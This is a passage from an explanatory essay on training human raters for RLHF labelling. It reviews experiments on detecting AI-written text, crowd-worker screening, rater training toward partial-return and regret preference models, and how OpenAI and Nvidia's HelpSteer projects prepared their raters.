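- **Instructions**, at $1.25 a task, the same pay as without training. Workers read that they should look for repetition and for false or contradictory statements, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
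- **Worked examples**, at $1.75. Workers judged three practice passages. After each guess they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
- **Paired examples**, at $2.25. Workers saw the same three passages, each next to one from the other source with the same opening. They picked the machine's version, then saw the answer and the explanation.

The researchers aimed to pay about $10 an hour, so the worked examples took roughly three extra minutes and the paired examples six.

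The new workers made 5,850 judgements. In the table below, precision is the share of texts labelled "machine" that GPT-3 wrote, recall is the share of GPT-3 texts that workers identified, and F1 combines the two. Alpha is Krippendorff's measure of agreement.

| Training (overall accuracy) | Domain | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Alpha | Guessed "human" | Answered "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
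| None (0.50) | Stories | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 62% | 48% |
| | News | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 66% | 52% |
| | Recipes | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 66% | 51% |
| Instructions (0.52) | Stories | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 58% | 46% |
| | News | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 63% | 52% |
| | Recipes | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 68% | 50% |
| Worked examples (0.55) | Stories | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 54% | 64% |
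| | News | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 58% | 66% |
| | Recipes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 55% | 64% |
| Paired examples (0.53) | Stories | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 48% | 57% |
| | News | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 54% | 50% |
| | Recipes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 54% | 54% |

Only the worked examples raised overall accuracy significantly. The gain was about 5.6 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 8.7 points. No single domain showed a significant gain, but each had only 130 workers per group, too few to reliably detect a gain of a few points. The untrained workers came from the earlier experiment, so differences between the two pools of workers could explain part of this small overall gain.

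Some of the training's effect was to make workers more suspicious. Untrained workers had called about two-thirds of the texts human, although GPT-3 wrote half of them. After the worked examples, workers caught 53% of the machine-written stories instead of 36%, and they still mistook about 40% of the human stories for machine-written ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. On news, they caught 45% instead of 37%, but the share of human articles they mistook for machine-written ones rose from about 32% to 39%. The news readers had mostly become readier to answer "machine", much as the physicians in Kogan's trial became readier to find fault. (The error rates for human texts are calculated from the table.)

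The workers also became more confident, like the supervisors after the Mayo workshop. With the worked examples, the share of "definitely" answers across the three domains rose from about 50% to 65%, an increase nearly three times as large as the gain in accuracy.

Agreement stayed close to chance throughout. It was highest, at 0.11, among the workers who read instructions and then judged stories, and they were right exactly half the time.

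A project could try to make up for weak raters by collecting many labels and taking a majority vote. If each worker is right only 50% of the time, voting doesn't improve accuracy. If each is right 55% of the time, a vote of 101 workers would be right only about 84% of the time, even if their errors were independent. At $1.75 for five judgements, that vote would cost about $35 per text.

### Form and content

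The training had a larger effect on what workers paid attention to. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 comments from untrained workers and 150 from workers trained with the worked examples.

| Reason concerned | Untrained | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form, such as grammar, style or level of detail | 47.1% | 32.5% |
| Content, such as factual accuracy or coherence | 24.6% | 50.0% |
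| What machines can or can't do | 28.3% | 17.5% |

Untrained workers often used the same feature to reach opposite conclusions. One thought that AI usually has terrible grammar, while another took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of a human writer because a computer wouldn't leave it out. Many underestimated GPT-3, assuming, for example, that a machine couldn't write about a pirate who would rather be at home with his family.

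Three examples with explanations doubled the share of workers' reasons that were about content. Some of the increase may have come from workers copying the explanations, which also focused on content. One explanation was that a story was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere, and a worker could repeat that criticism without reading the next story any more carefully.

The researchers had also tried a more demanding exercise, in which workers rewrote the machine's text to make it more human. Fewer than 30% of the workers stayed with it, and the researchers had to reject over half the submissions. The hospital studies suggest that practice matters, but crowd workers can leave for an easier task. Clark and colleagues still recommend worked examples for small batches on Mechanical Turk, and suggest that qualified raters with extended training may do better. Extended training is more realistic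 for projects that keep paid raters for months, because the cost of a course is spread over thousands of labels instead of five.

### Guessing authorship is not judging quality

Authorship is convenient to test because the right answer is indisputable. But a rater can know who wrote a recipe without knowing whether the recipe works. In RLHF, a model usually writes both responses, so even a rater who could detect AI text perfectly would not know from that which one to prefer.

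There may also have been little to learn. The researchers gave GPT-3 three human-written texts of the same kind to imitate, and 100 words of the result may contain no reliable sign of its source. By contrast, anyone who looks up the one-hour drive to Canberra will find the error. The 55% is therefore a poor guide to how much a few minutes of training would help raters who check facts. The shift towards content is more relevant to them, although nobody in the experiment had to judge which of two texts was better.

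### Learning with immediate feedback

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) still cites the 55% figure as evidence that training doesn't close the gap between human and AI writing, but newer experiments have had more encouraging results.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each with one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A random half of the participants saw the right answer after every pair, with no explanation or advice on what to look for. This group identified the passages correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got their results only at the end.

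Accuracy rose over the session only in the feedback group. The researchers' fitted trend implies a rise from roughly 55% on the first pair to 74% on the last. At that rate, three pairs would add about four points, close to what the Mechanical Turk workers gained from three examples. The workers' training may have been too short, but the people, models and tasks differed too much for this match to prove it.

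Feedback also helped people judge when they were right. Participants who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time without feedback, but with feedback the most confident answers were the most accurate. Average confidence was about the same in both groups. Readability was a likely source of false confidence, since people tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was written by a human. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when that assumption was true. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4, so they still relied on the assumption, but less.

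The participants were mostly university students and graduates, and nobody tested them again later, so the skill may have faded. The method also needs a right answer for every practice item, which a labelling project can't supply when two good responses differ only in tone.

Some people seem to learn to recognize AI-written text without a course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five freelancers who regularly wrote or edited with language models. With no training or feedback, the five misjudged only one of 300 articles by majority vote. Four people who didn't use language models for writing correctly identified 57% of the AI articles in the first batch of 60, but also mislabeled 52% of the human ones as AI.

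The experienced group knew which words and formulaic structures models overuse, whereas the others treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day sees many texts whose source they know, which gives them many examples to learn from. But the researchers found one excellent detector and then looked for four more people with a similar background, so some of the skill may come from being the kind of person who edits for a living rather than from practice. The skill was also less robust in some people than in others. One of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none after the researchers had the model disguise its style.

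Exposure to AI doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Milička and colleagues found no link between accuracy and how often people used AI, but they asked about AI use in general. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which reasoning ability predicted detection, while smartphone and social media use did not. Neither result contradicts the idea that editing AI text in particular helps.

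Longer practice can also reduce accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers judged AI and human news fragments almost identically. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". The improvement can't have helped much, since readers could barely tell the two sources apart, but the decline is a reason to keep sessions short.

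### Screening, training and bonuses

Labelling is closer to what RLHF raters do than guessing authorship is. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, collected 68,000 labels from Mechanical Turk workers on four tasks, each with five possible answers:

- estimating how many people are in a picture
- rating how positive or negative a tweet is
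- finding the word that doesn't belong in a list
- judging how credible a tweet about an event is

The first three tasks used five setups: no screening or training, a check of workers' records on the site, a reading comprehension test, training, or both the test and training. Each setup ran with and without a bonus that doubled the pay of workers whose answers matched the majority's. Forty workers labelled 50 items in every combination of task and condition.

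The researchers report that screening and training both improved accuracy, and that bonuses added little except in the simplest conditions. Untrained, unscreened workers got 55% to 80% of labels right on the harder tasks, and screened or trained workers got 65% to 90%.

But the training condition also screened workers. They studied examples and rules for the task, then had to label eight of ten test items correctly before they could start. Suppose half the applicants are careful and get 90% right, and the other half are careless and get 50% right. About 93% of the careful workers would pass the test, but only 5% of the careless ones. Average accuracy would rise from 70% among all applicants to 88% among those who passed, even if nobody learned anything. The experiment therefore supports giving people a lesson followed by a test, but can't show that the lesson helped.

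The effects also depended on how correctness was judged. The researchers compared each label with both the workers' most common answer and a reference, such as an expert's rating. Cramér's V measures how much the condition mattered, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The values below are calculated from the reported test statistics across all ten conditions.

| Task | Matching other workers | Matching the reference |
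|---|---|---|
| People in pictures | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Word that doesn't belong | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.05 |

These effects are small. If about 75% of labels were correct overall, a V of 0.05 means that the conditions typically differed from the average by about two percentage points, and a V of 0.13 means nearly six. Differences between particular pairs of conditions could be larger. Mitra and colleagues graded those from "very weak" (below 0.15) to "moderately strong" (0.25 to 0.3).

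On every task, the conditions affected workers' agreement with one another more than their agreement with the reference. For the pictures, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Like the test on the Tilburg feedback forms, this one treated results from the same person as independent, and a correlation of only 0.05 between one worker's results would make the difference non-significant.

Only workers who had passed both the reading test and the training did the credibility task, so it compared ways of paying them and checking their work. Some earned a bonus for matching the majority. Others earned a bonus under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme in which workers also predict how others will answer and earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. A third group competed to give the most plausible answer and reason, and a fourth picked the best of the competitors'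 answers.

None of these arrangements brought workers measurably closer to the reference, which came from three librarians. Workers agreed with the majority most when they were offered a bonus for doing so. A labelling project that rewards agreement could likewise get more agreement without getting better labels.

Mitra and colleagues make a good economic argument for training. They point out that a project pays to train each worker once but pays for a second check on every item.

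### Crowd workers and language models in 2026

Projects can now use language models instead of training crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning, from each of 14 political science papers. The three researchers, all doctoral students, worked from the same written rules as 165 crowd workers and 13 language models.

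On 20 texts per paper, the crowd workers' average alpha with the students was 0.199, compared with 0.329 for the models (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.033 to 0.226). The models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did on 11 of the 14 papers. All the figures are low partly because the researchers chose half the texts for being hard.

The students are an unreliable reference. They knew political science but had no training in these tasks, and they deliberately didn't discuss difficult cases. On larger samples of 100 texts, their average alpha with one another was only about 0.45. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, also helped draft the rules, which may have made them easier for models to follow. The crowd workers had no training either, so the comparison can't show whether training would have closed the gap.

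In one paper, clearer rules made crowd workers much more consistent with one another, but there was little evidence that they moved the workers towards the students' judgements. The researchers rewrote the rules with better definitions and guidance on mixed cases, then gave the old version to ten workers and the new one to twelve. The workers' alpha with one another rose from 0.047 to 0.355. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60.3% to 65.8% of labels, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

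The researchers also checked whether workers' political knowledge, news reading, education or time spent on the survey predicted their agreement with the students. None did once the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks. With about 11 workers per task, they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason to test applicants on the task itself instead of relying on their background.

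Crowd workers can also use a language model to do the work for them, and Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to discourage this. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters suspected that a model had written 17.9% of the responses to an online survey. Responses flagged by the study's other detection methods were more polished and detailed than the rest. Scales such as QuAL give detailed comments higher scores, so a project that pays for specific comments may end up paying for ones that a language model wrote.

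## Training people to follow the preference model an algorithm assumes

Crowd workers can learn what to look for in a text or picture, and also how to turn what they value into choices that fit the formula engineers use to interpret those choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this kind of training in randomized experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026).

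The formula is the preference model, and someone has to decide what its scores measure. For two chatbot answers, the scores measure how good each answer is. For a robot or a vehicle, raters usually compare two short clips of behaviour, called segments. An engineer can score a segment only on what happened during it, or also on the vehicle's position at the end.

### Partial return and regret

The raters judged a simple delivery game in which a van moves around a grid one cell at a time. In its simplest form, each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the game. (The maps in the experiments also had rougher roads, roadblocks, and sheep that cost 50 points and ended the game.)

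The partial return of a segment, G, is the sum of the points the van earns during it. Regret is the number of points the segment loses compared with the best possible play from the same start:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\,G + V^*(\text{end})\,\right]$$

Here V* is the highest total the van can still earn from a given position. Perfect play has a regret of 0.

Each preference model puts its own statistic into the same logistic curve:

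$$P_{\text{return}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

The second formula subtracts in the opposite order because lower regret is better.

Suppose the van starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In segment A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In segment B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing.

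| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best score still to come | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final score | −1 + 42 = 41 | −3 + 48 = 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial return | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Chance of being preferred, regret | 0.02 | 0.98 |

(The example counts each coin once. In the experiments coins stayed in place, so the van could earn them again on the way back.)

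The same points therefore lead to opposite labels. This matters when raters use one statistic and the algorithm is built on the other. Segments A and B take the same number of moves, so their partial returns differ only by the two coins. If raters keep choosing B because it heads for the goal, an algorithm built on partial return will learn a negative reward for coins.

Most RLHF research assumes that people choose by partial return, but they seem to choose more by regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that regret described human labels better. It also suggested that a well-designed interface could nudge people towards whichever model the engineers wanted.

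Engineers could instead switch to the regret model, but it makes learning harder because the algorithm has to re-estimate the best possible play whenever it revises its guess about the points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that no formula describes people perfectly, so some mismatch would remain. They tried to reduce the mismatch by changing how people label.

### Measuring conformity

The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how closely raters' choices conformed to a preference model. For each label, they took the probability p that the model gave to the rater's choice, then averaged −ln p over all labels. Choosing segment B adds a penalty of 2.13 under partial return but only 0.02 under regret. A model that always gave both segments equal probability would score 0.69.

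Before this calculation, the researchers multiplied all the points by a constant. For each set of labels, they used whichever of 25 constants gave the lowest cross-entropy. The constant allows for randomness in raters' choices. In the example, halving the points leaves A ahead on partial return but lowers its chance of being chosen from 0.88 to 0.73, which better describes raters who often make mistakes.

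They also reported a simpler measure, the share of labels that went to the segment with the better statistic. Everyone had learned the same points, so this share is a kind of accuracy, measured against the taught rule. It doesn't measure whether the rule is good.

### How raters learned the rule

For the main trial, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in paid studies. They randomly assigned them to partial-return training, regret training or a control group. The training had six steps:

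1. Raters learned the game by driving the van on practice maps, each of which introduced one or two rules.
2. They learned their statistic under a plain name and calculated it for three segments, with feedback. For partial return, the name was "score so far". The regret group learned to add the score so far to the most the van could still earn, and called the sum the "biggest possible final score".
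3. They labelled six practice pairs before anyone told them how to choose.
4. They read the rule, followed a detailed example and labelled six more pairs. After each choice, they saw whether it was correct and why.
5. They read how not to choose, and labelled another six pairs with feedback. The regret group, for instance, learned not to pick a path merely because it had the higher score so far.
6. They tried out the map used in the study and labelled 50 pairs from it without feedback.

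Both segments in a pair began at the same place, so the regret group never had to subtract anything from the best possible total. In the example, ranking A and B by their best possible final scores, 41 and 45, gives the same winner as ranking them by regret.

Both groups practised on the same pairs, which came from other maps and included some on which the two rules disagree. The method closely resembles frame-of-reference training, except that the shared standard is a sum instead of an expert consensus. The researchers paid each rater $7.50 and aimed for $15 an hour, which implies about half an hour per rater. People who received no training took about half as long.

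### Results of the trial

Each group ended up with ten raters, who labelled the same 500 pairs between them. Both trained groups conformed to their target model significantly more than the control group did (p < 0.01 for each).

Partial-return training had a large effect, with 75.5% of labels matching the rule, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Regret training had a smaller effect, 75.4% compared with 68.8%, because untrained people already leaned towards regret.

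The evidence for the regret effect is also weaker than its p-value suggests. The significance test treats every result as independent, as the test on the Tilburg feedback forms did, although each group's labels came from only ten people. The appendix also gives a p-value of 0.0025 for the difference in matching labels, but the reported percentages imply about 0.02, even if every label were independent.

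The groups also answered different questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained raters were asked which path had the highest score so far, or the highest "biggest possible final score". Some of the conformity may come from the new question rather than the training. Separating the two effects would have required a group that got the new question and a short definition but no practice.

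They also discarded the labels of people who did poorly on a quiz about the game or who chose a path ending at a sheep, and recruited replacements. This removed nine of the 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of the 11 in the regret group. Chance could occasionally produce a gap like that. Alternatively, regret training may have taught people the game itself, since they had to practise finding the best route.

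If training also improved raters' understanding of the game, some of the extra conformity would reflect that understanding. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this effect was small. They argue that if training had only improved understanding, one group's labels would have fitted best under both preference models, and no group's did. However, the regret group's labels fitted both the regret model and the partial-return model better than the control group's labels did. A better grasp of the game would produce this pattern, so it may explain part of the regret effect.

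In the regret group, people who followed the rule more often on the last six practice pairs didn't tend to follow it more often in the main task. The correlation was −0.14, though ten people are too few to rule out a real link.

### Why only regret training clearly improved the learned rewards

The researchers next tested whether the labels were more useful. They divided each group's labels into training sets, learned a reward function from each set, and found the best way to drive under that function. They scored the driving with the true points, which the algorithm had not been given. They called a score near-optimal if it was above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is a van that moves at random and 1 is perfect driving.

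When the algorithm assumed the regret model, labels from the regret-trained group produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did. Labels from the partial-return group did comparatively badly with the partial-return model, even though training had changed those raters the most.

The appendix traces this failure to a weakness of partial return. Suppose an algorithm wrongly learns that each move earns 1 point instead of costing 1. Each segment has three moves, so A's partial return rises from −1 to 5 and B's from −3 to 3. The difference is still 2, so the model predicts the same labels. Even labels that follow the rule perfectly can't reveal the mistake, however many there are. The mistake matters because a van that earns a point for every move does best by driving around forever and never reaching the goal.

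Pairs in which one segment ends early can reveal the mistake. If the van reaches the goal in one move in one segment and makes three moves in the other, the mistake adds 2 points to the first and 6 to the second, so the difference between them changes. The team had deliberately included such pairs in earlier work. In this trial they chose moves at random to be more realistic, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had a segment that ended early.

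To check the explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one segment reached the goal early, and calculated the labels from the true points. Learning with the partial-return model then produced near-optimal driving more often for all three groups. The added pairs made little difference to learning with the regret model, so the benefit didn't come just from having more labels. At least part of the problem was therefore the choice of pairs, which rater training could not have fixed.

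Labels from people trained to follow regret also worked better than the other labels with the partial-return model when the training sets were large. A possible reason comes from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), which shows what an algorithm built on partial return learns when labels follow regret. It learns how much worse each move is than the best one available, called the optimal advantage, instead of the points.

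If the coins in segment A lie on the first two cells, its three moves have advantages of −1, −1 and −2, which add up to minus its regret. Every move in segment B has an advantage of 0. A van that always takes the move with the highest value will drive perfectly without planning ahead, even though the algorithm has learned the wrong quantity. Errors in learning can prevent this, for example if a circular route gets a positive total and the van keeps going round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result, leaving that to future work.

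The 2025 version concludes that all three of its interventions led to more aligned reward functions, but its results don't support this for partial-return training. The positive result for regret training also needs repeating with other raters, because the researchers split the labels at random ten times but each split reused labels from the same ten people.

### Applying the rule to a new task

The trial taught raters the rule on the same game they later judged. In practice, a trainer would have to teach it on a task with known answers and hope that raters apply it to one where nobody knows the answers. The revised version tests whether the rule carries over by adding a second game, set in space. Players lose 5 points for an ordinary move, 15 for a move through an asteroid field and 100 for the worst ending, and they gain 3 for a gold nugget.

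Three new groups of ten learned the delivery game, with or without one of the rules, then learned the space game and labelled pairs from it. Partial-return training carried over to the space game, where 86.3% of labels matched the rule, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Regret training did not carry over, as 72.6% of labels matched its rule, compared with 72.9% in the control group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the regret group was tired after learning two games and a harder rule. They asked both trained groups to rate the experience on seven-point scales.

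| Average answer | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of focusing (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Own skill at working out the statistic (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| How often they agreed with the rule (7 = always) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All three differences were significant, and the first two had not appeared in the original trial, where both kinds of training worked.

This is modest evidence for fatigue, since 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The answers about skill suggest a simpler explanation, that the rule was too hard to apply in an unfamiliar game. Adding up the score so far is easy, but finding the highest possible final score requires working out the best route from wherever the segment ends. Training may also have had little room to help, since untrained raters in the space game already followed regret on 72.9% of pairs, and training had brought raters to only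 75.4% in the original game.

Labels from the regret-trained group nevertheless led to better learned rewards in the space game than the control group's labels did. The partial-return group had shown the opposite mismatch, so conformity to the preference model is a poor guide to how useful the labels will be.

### Displaying the statistic and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two interventions without a training course. In the first, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it and asked which segment showed better behaviour, without telling raters to use the number. In the second, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

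| Intervention | Raters per group | Labels matching partial return, control → influenced | Labels matching regret, control → influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the statistic | 50 to 65 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

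Displaying the statistic worked for both models and generally improved the learned rewards too. But a real project can't do this, because calculating the statistic requires the reward function the project is trying to learn. The result is more useful as a benchmark. In the original game, trained raters conformed about as closely as people who were shown the statistic. About a quarter of the labels in each group didn't match, perhaps partly because some segments were tied.

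The new question about immediate outcomes moved people about half as far towards partial return as training did, with almost no extra effort. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect on conformity. Learned rewards were better with both questions, but nine raters per group are too few to be confident in that result. The researchers also discarded the labels of 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment.

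Rewording can also backfire. In a later experiment, the van could enter a tunnel and come out at random from one of several others, possibly on top of a sheep. A sensible decision could now end badly, so the researchers added a third preference model, which scores a segment by how much it changes the van's expected total. This score includes the effects of luck, whereas regret measures only the quality of the decisions. The question written for the third model didn't significantly move raters towards it, but their labels fitted the regret model better than the control group's did (p < 0.01).

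A labelling project should test new wording on a small group before using it. Training gives more control over how people interpret the question, but it takes at least 15 extra minutes per rater, and longer if the rule is hard to apply.

### Steering raters or listening to them

The partial-return group's answers add to the concern that trained raters report the trainer's preferences instead of their own. The researchers asked the trained raters how often they agreed that the rule picks the better path, on a scale where 7 meant always. The regret group averaged 6.3, but the partial-return group only 4.2. The partial-return raters presumably gave many labels they wouldn't have chosen on their own.

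Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their training tries to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is a bit like asking people to give distances in metres because the software reads every number as metres. A rater who wants the van to reach the goal can still truthfully report that segment A has the higher score so far, and an algorithm built on that question can use the answer. On this view, it is the labels from untrained raters that are misleading, since they could teach the algorithm that coins are bad.

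This reply is convincing for the delivery game, where the researchers gave everyone the same values as points. The space game adds some support, because raters trained on partial return applied the rule to a different set of points, so they had learned a way of choosing rather than just the values of one game.

The separation is harder to maintain with real opinions. Practice with feedback requires correct answers, and for chatbots those answers depend on someone's values. The reply also assumes people have settled values that the training can leave unchanged.

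Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that people often have no opinion until asked, especially on questions of value, and then construct one from cues in the wording. When they removed the raters who answered most inconsistently from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

If they are right, both the objection and the reply are weaker. Asking raters "Which path do you prefer?" also shapes their answers, so leaving raters untrained doesn't avoid influencing them. But training might then create the values it is supposed to help people express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly accept this view. The revised version of their paper describes RLHF labels as closer to survey answers than to observations of stable preferences, and cites evidence that raters sometimes override their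 own judgement when they know a system will learn from them.

Whether steering is acceptable also depends on why the project asks people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters:

- As an extension of the designers, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for.
- As evidence, they help the designers find out something, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive.
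- As an authority, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

Correcting raters in the first role is unobjectionable because the designers are entitled to overrule them anyway. Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' answers as a clear sign of this role. In the second role, training is helpful if it makes raters better at judging facts, but harmful if the project is meant to survey existing opinion. In the third role, training raters towards the designers' answers would defeat the purpose.

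The delivery training mixes these roles. The designers choose the rule, as they would if the raters were an extension of themselves, but in a real project the values would have to come from the raters. Coyne recommends dividing the work so that each part of a label has one clear role. For chatbots, a project could train raters strictly on how to check a fact but not on which tone to prefer.

### Why the choice of model rarely matters for chatbots

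The usual chatbot comparison has no room for a conflict between partial return and regret. Each answer is a single step, and the label treats the conversation as if it ended there. Nothing remains to be earned after either answer, so V*(end) is 0 and the difference in regret is

$$\left(V^* - r(B)\right) - \left(V^* - r(A)\right) = r(A) - r(B)$$

This is also the difference in partial return. Both models then reduce to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and predict the same labels, so training raters to follow one rather than the other would achieve nothing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their approach to be most useful for language models that do longer tasks.

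The models also predict different preferences when an answer affects what happens next. Suppose a chatbot replies to the question about Canberra by asking whether the user has a car. The reply does little by itself, but it could lead to a much better plan. A rater who judges immediate outcomes would prefer a competent generic itinerary, while one who judges decision-making might prefer the question.

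The second rater also has to guess how well the chatbot would use the reply. Judging by regret means assuming the best possible continuation, just as segment B is worth choosing only if the van then makes its last two moves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters' beliefs about a system's abilities influence their labels, and ask which beliefs raters should ideally hold. A trainer who wanted raters to judge by regret would need to tell them what to assume about the chatbot's next answer.

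Knox and colleagues point out that standard training ignores how one chatbot reply affects the next, even though chatbots already hold long conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know of no wide use of multi-turn comparisons in training. Teaching raters the preference model would also be harder than in a game, because nobody can add up the points in a conversation. For such cases, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest rewording the question raters are asked, although in their experiments this worked less reliably than training raters on a familiar task.

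## How the HelpSteer and OpenAI projects trained their raters

The large chatbot projects that describe their methods taught raters written guidelines and combined the teaching with screening and filtering. Nobody has reported teaching a preference model to raters on such a project. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, researchers usually give raters detailed instructions that cover edge cases, screen them for the necessary skills, and then keep those who agree with one another and with experts.

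### OpenAI's summarization raters

In 2019, OpenAI used freelancers from Scale AI, a company that recruits and manages raters. In one task, they read a text and picked the best of several summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) estimates that they agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on that task and 44% on another. Chance agreement is below 50% when there are more than two options, so these figures aren't comparable with those for pairs. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* later explained that the raters often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the trained models' quality reflected this.

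For its next summarization project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. It onboarded them, built an interface for them to use and answered their questions as they worked. On one set of summary pairs, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so more training could have done little to improve the raters' agreement with them unless the researchers first settled their own disagreements. When the researchers discussed the pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%, but their judgements were no longer independent.

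*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also shows how much agreement depends on the difficulty of the pairs being compared. Without discussion, the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. Giving raters easier pairs could therefore make them appear to have improved.

The onboarding may have helped, but OpenAI had also changed the people, the pay, the interface and its contact with the raters. The later paper reports that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

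### InstructGPT's screened and held-out raters

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the team of about 40 contractors who supplied the training data. Some of the prompts were controversial or sensitive, so OpenAI selected people who did well on a screening test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups and how well they spotted potentially harmful answers.

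Training continued after onboarding. The raters had detailed written instructions and a shared chat room for questions, and OpenAI says researchers also gave direct feedback on specific examples. This is closer to the hospital programmes that combined practice with a return visit than to a single workshop.

These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5). Held-out raters, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3). Even if the margins are standard errors, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.02).

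This doesn't mean the screening or training made the raters worse. The test selected people for noticing harm, and people who think about how several groups might react to an answer could easily disagree more. The two groups may also have judged different answers. The summarization project found a 15-point difference between easy and hard pairs, so a slightly easier mix could account for the whole gap. If the held-out raters went through the same onboarding, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training.

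### HelpSteer's course and test

HelpSteer is a series of public datasets from the chip maker Nvidia. For the first one, described in *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Candidates first did preliminary assignments, including an English test. Those who qualified took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.

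The guidelines defined each attribute and each level of the scale, and included some scored examples. The project therefore covered much of performance dimension training and part of frame-of-reference training. In a full frame-of-reference course, raters also discuss why their scores differ from an expert's, but the description doesn't include this step.

The 35 responses could have taught raters something, but they could also have screened out weak raters, as the test in Mitra and colleagues' crowd experiment did. The description doesn't give a pass mark or any scores from before the course, so the two effects can't be separated. Only one rater scored each response in the finished dataset, so agreement between raters can't be measured from it.

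### Agreement in HelpSteer2

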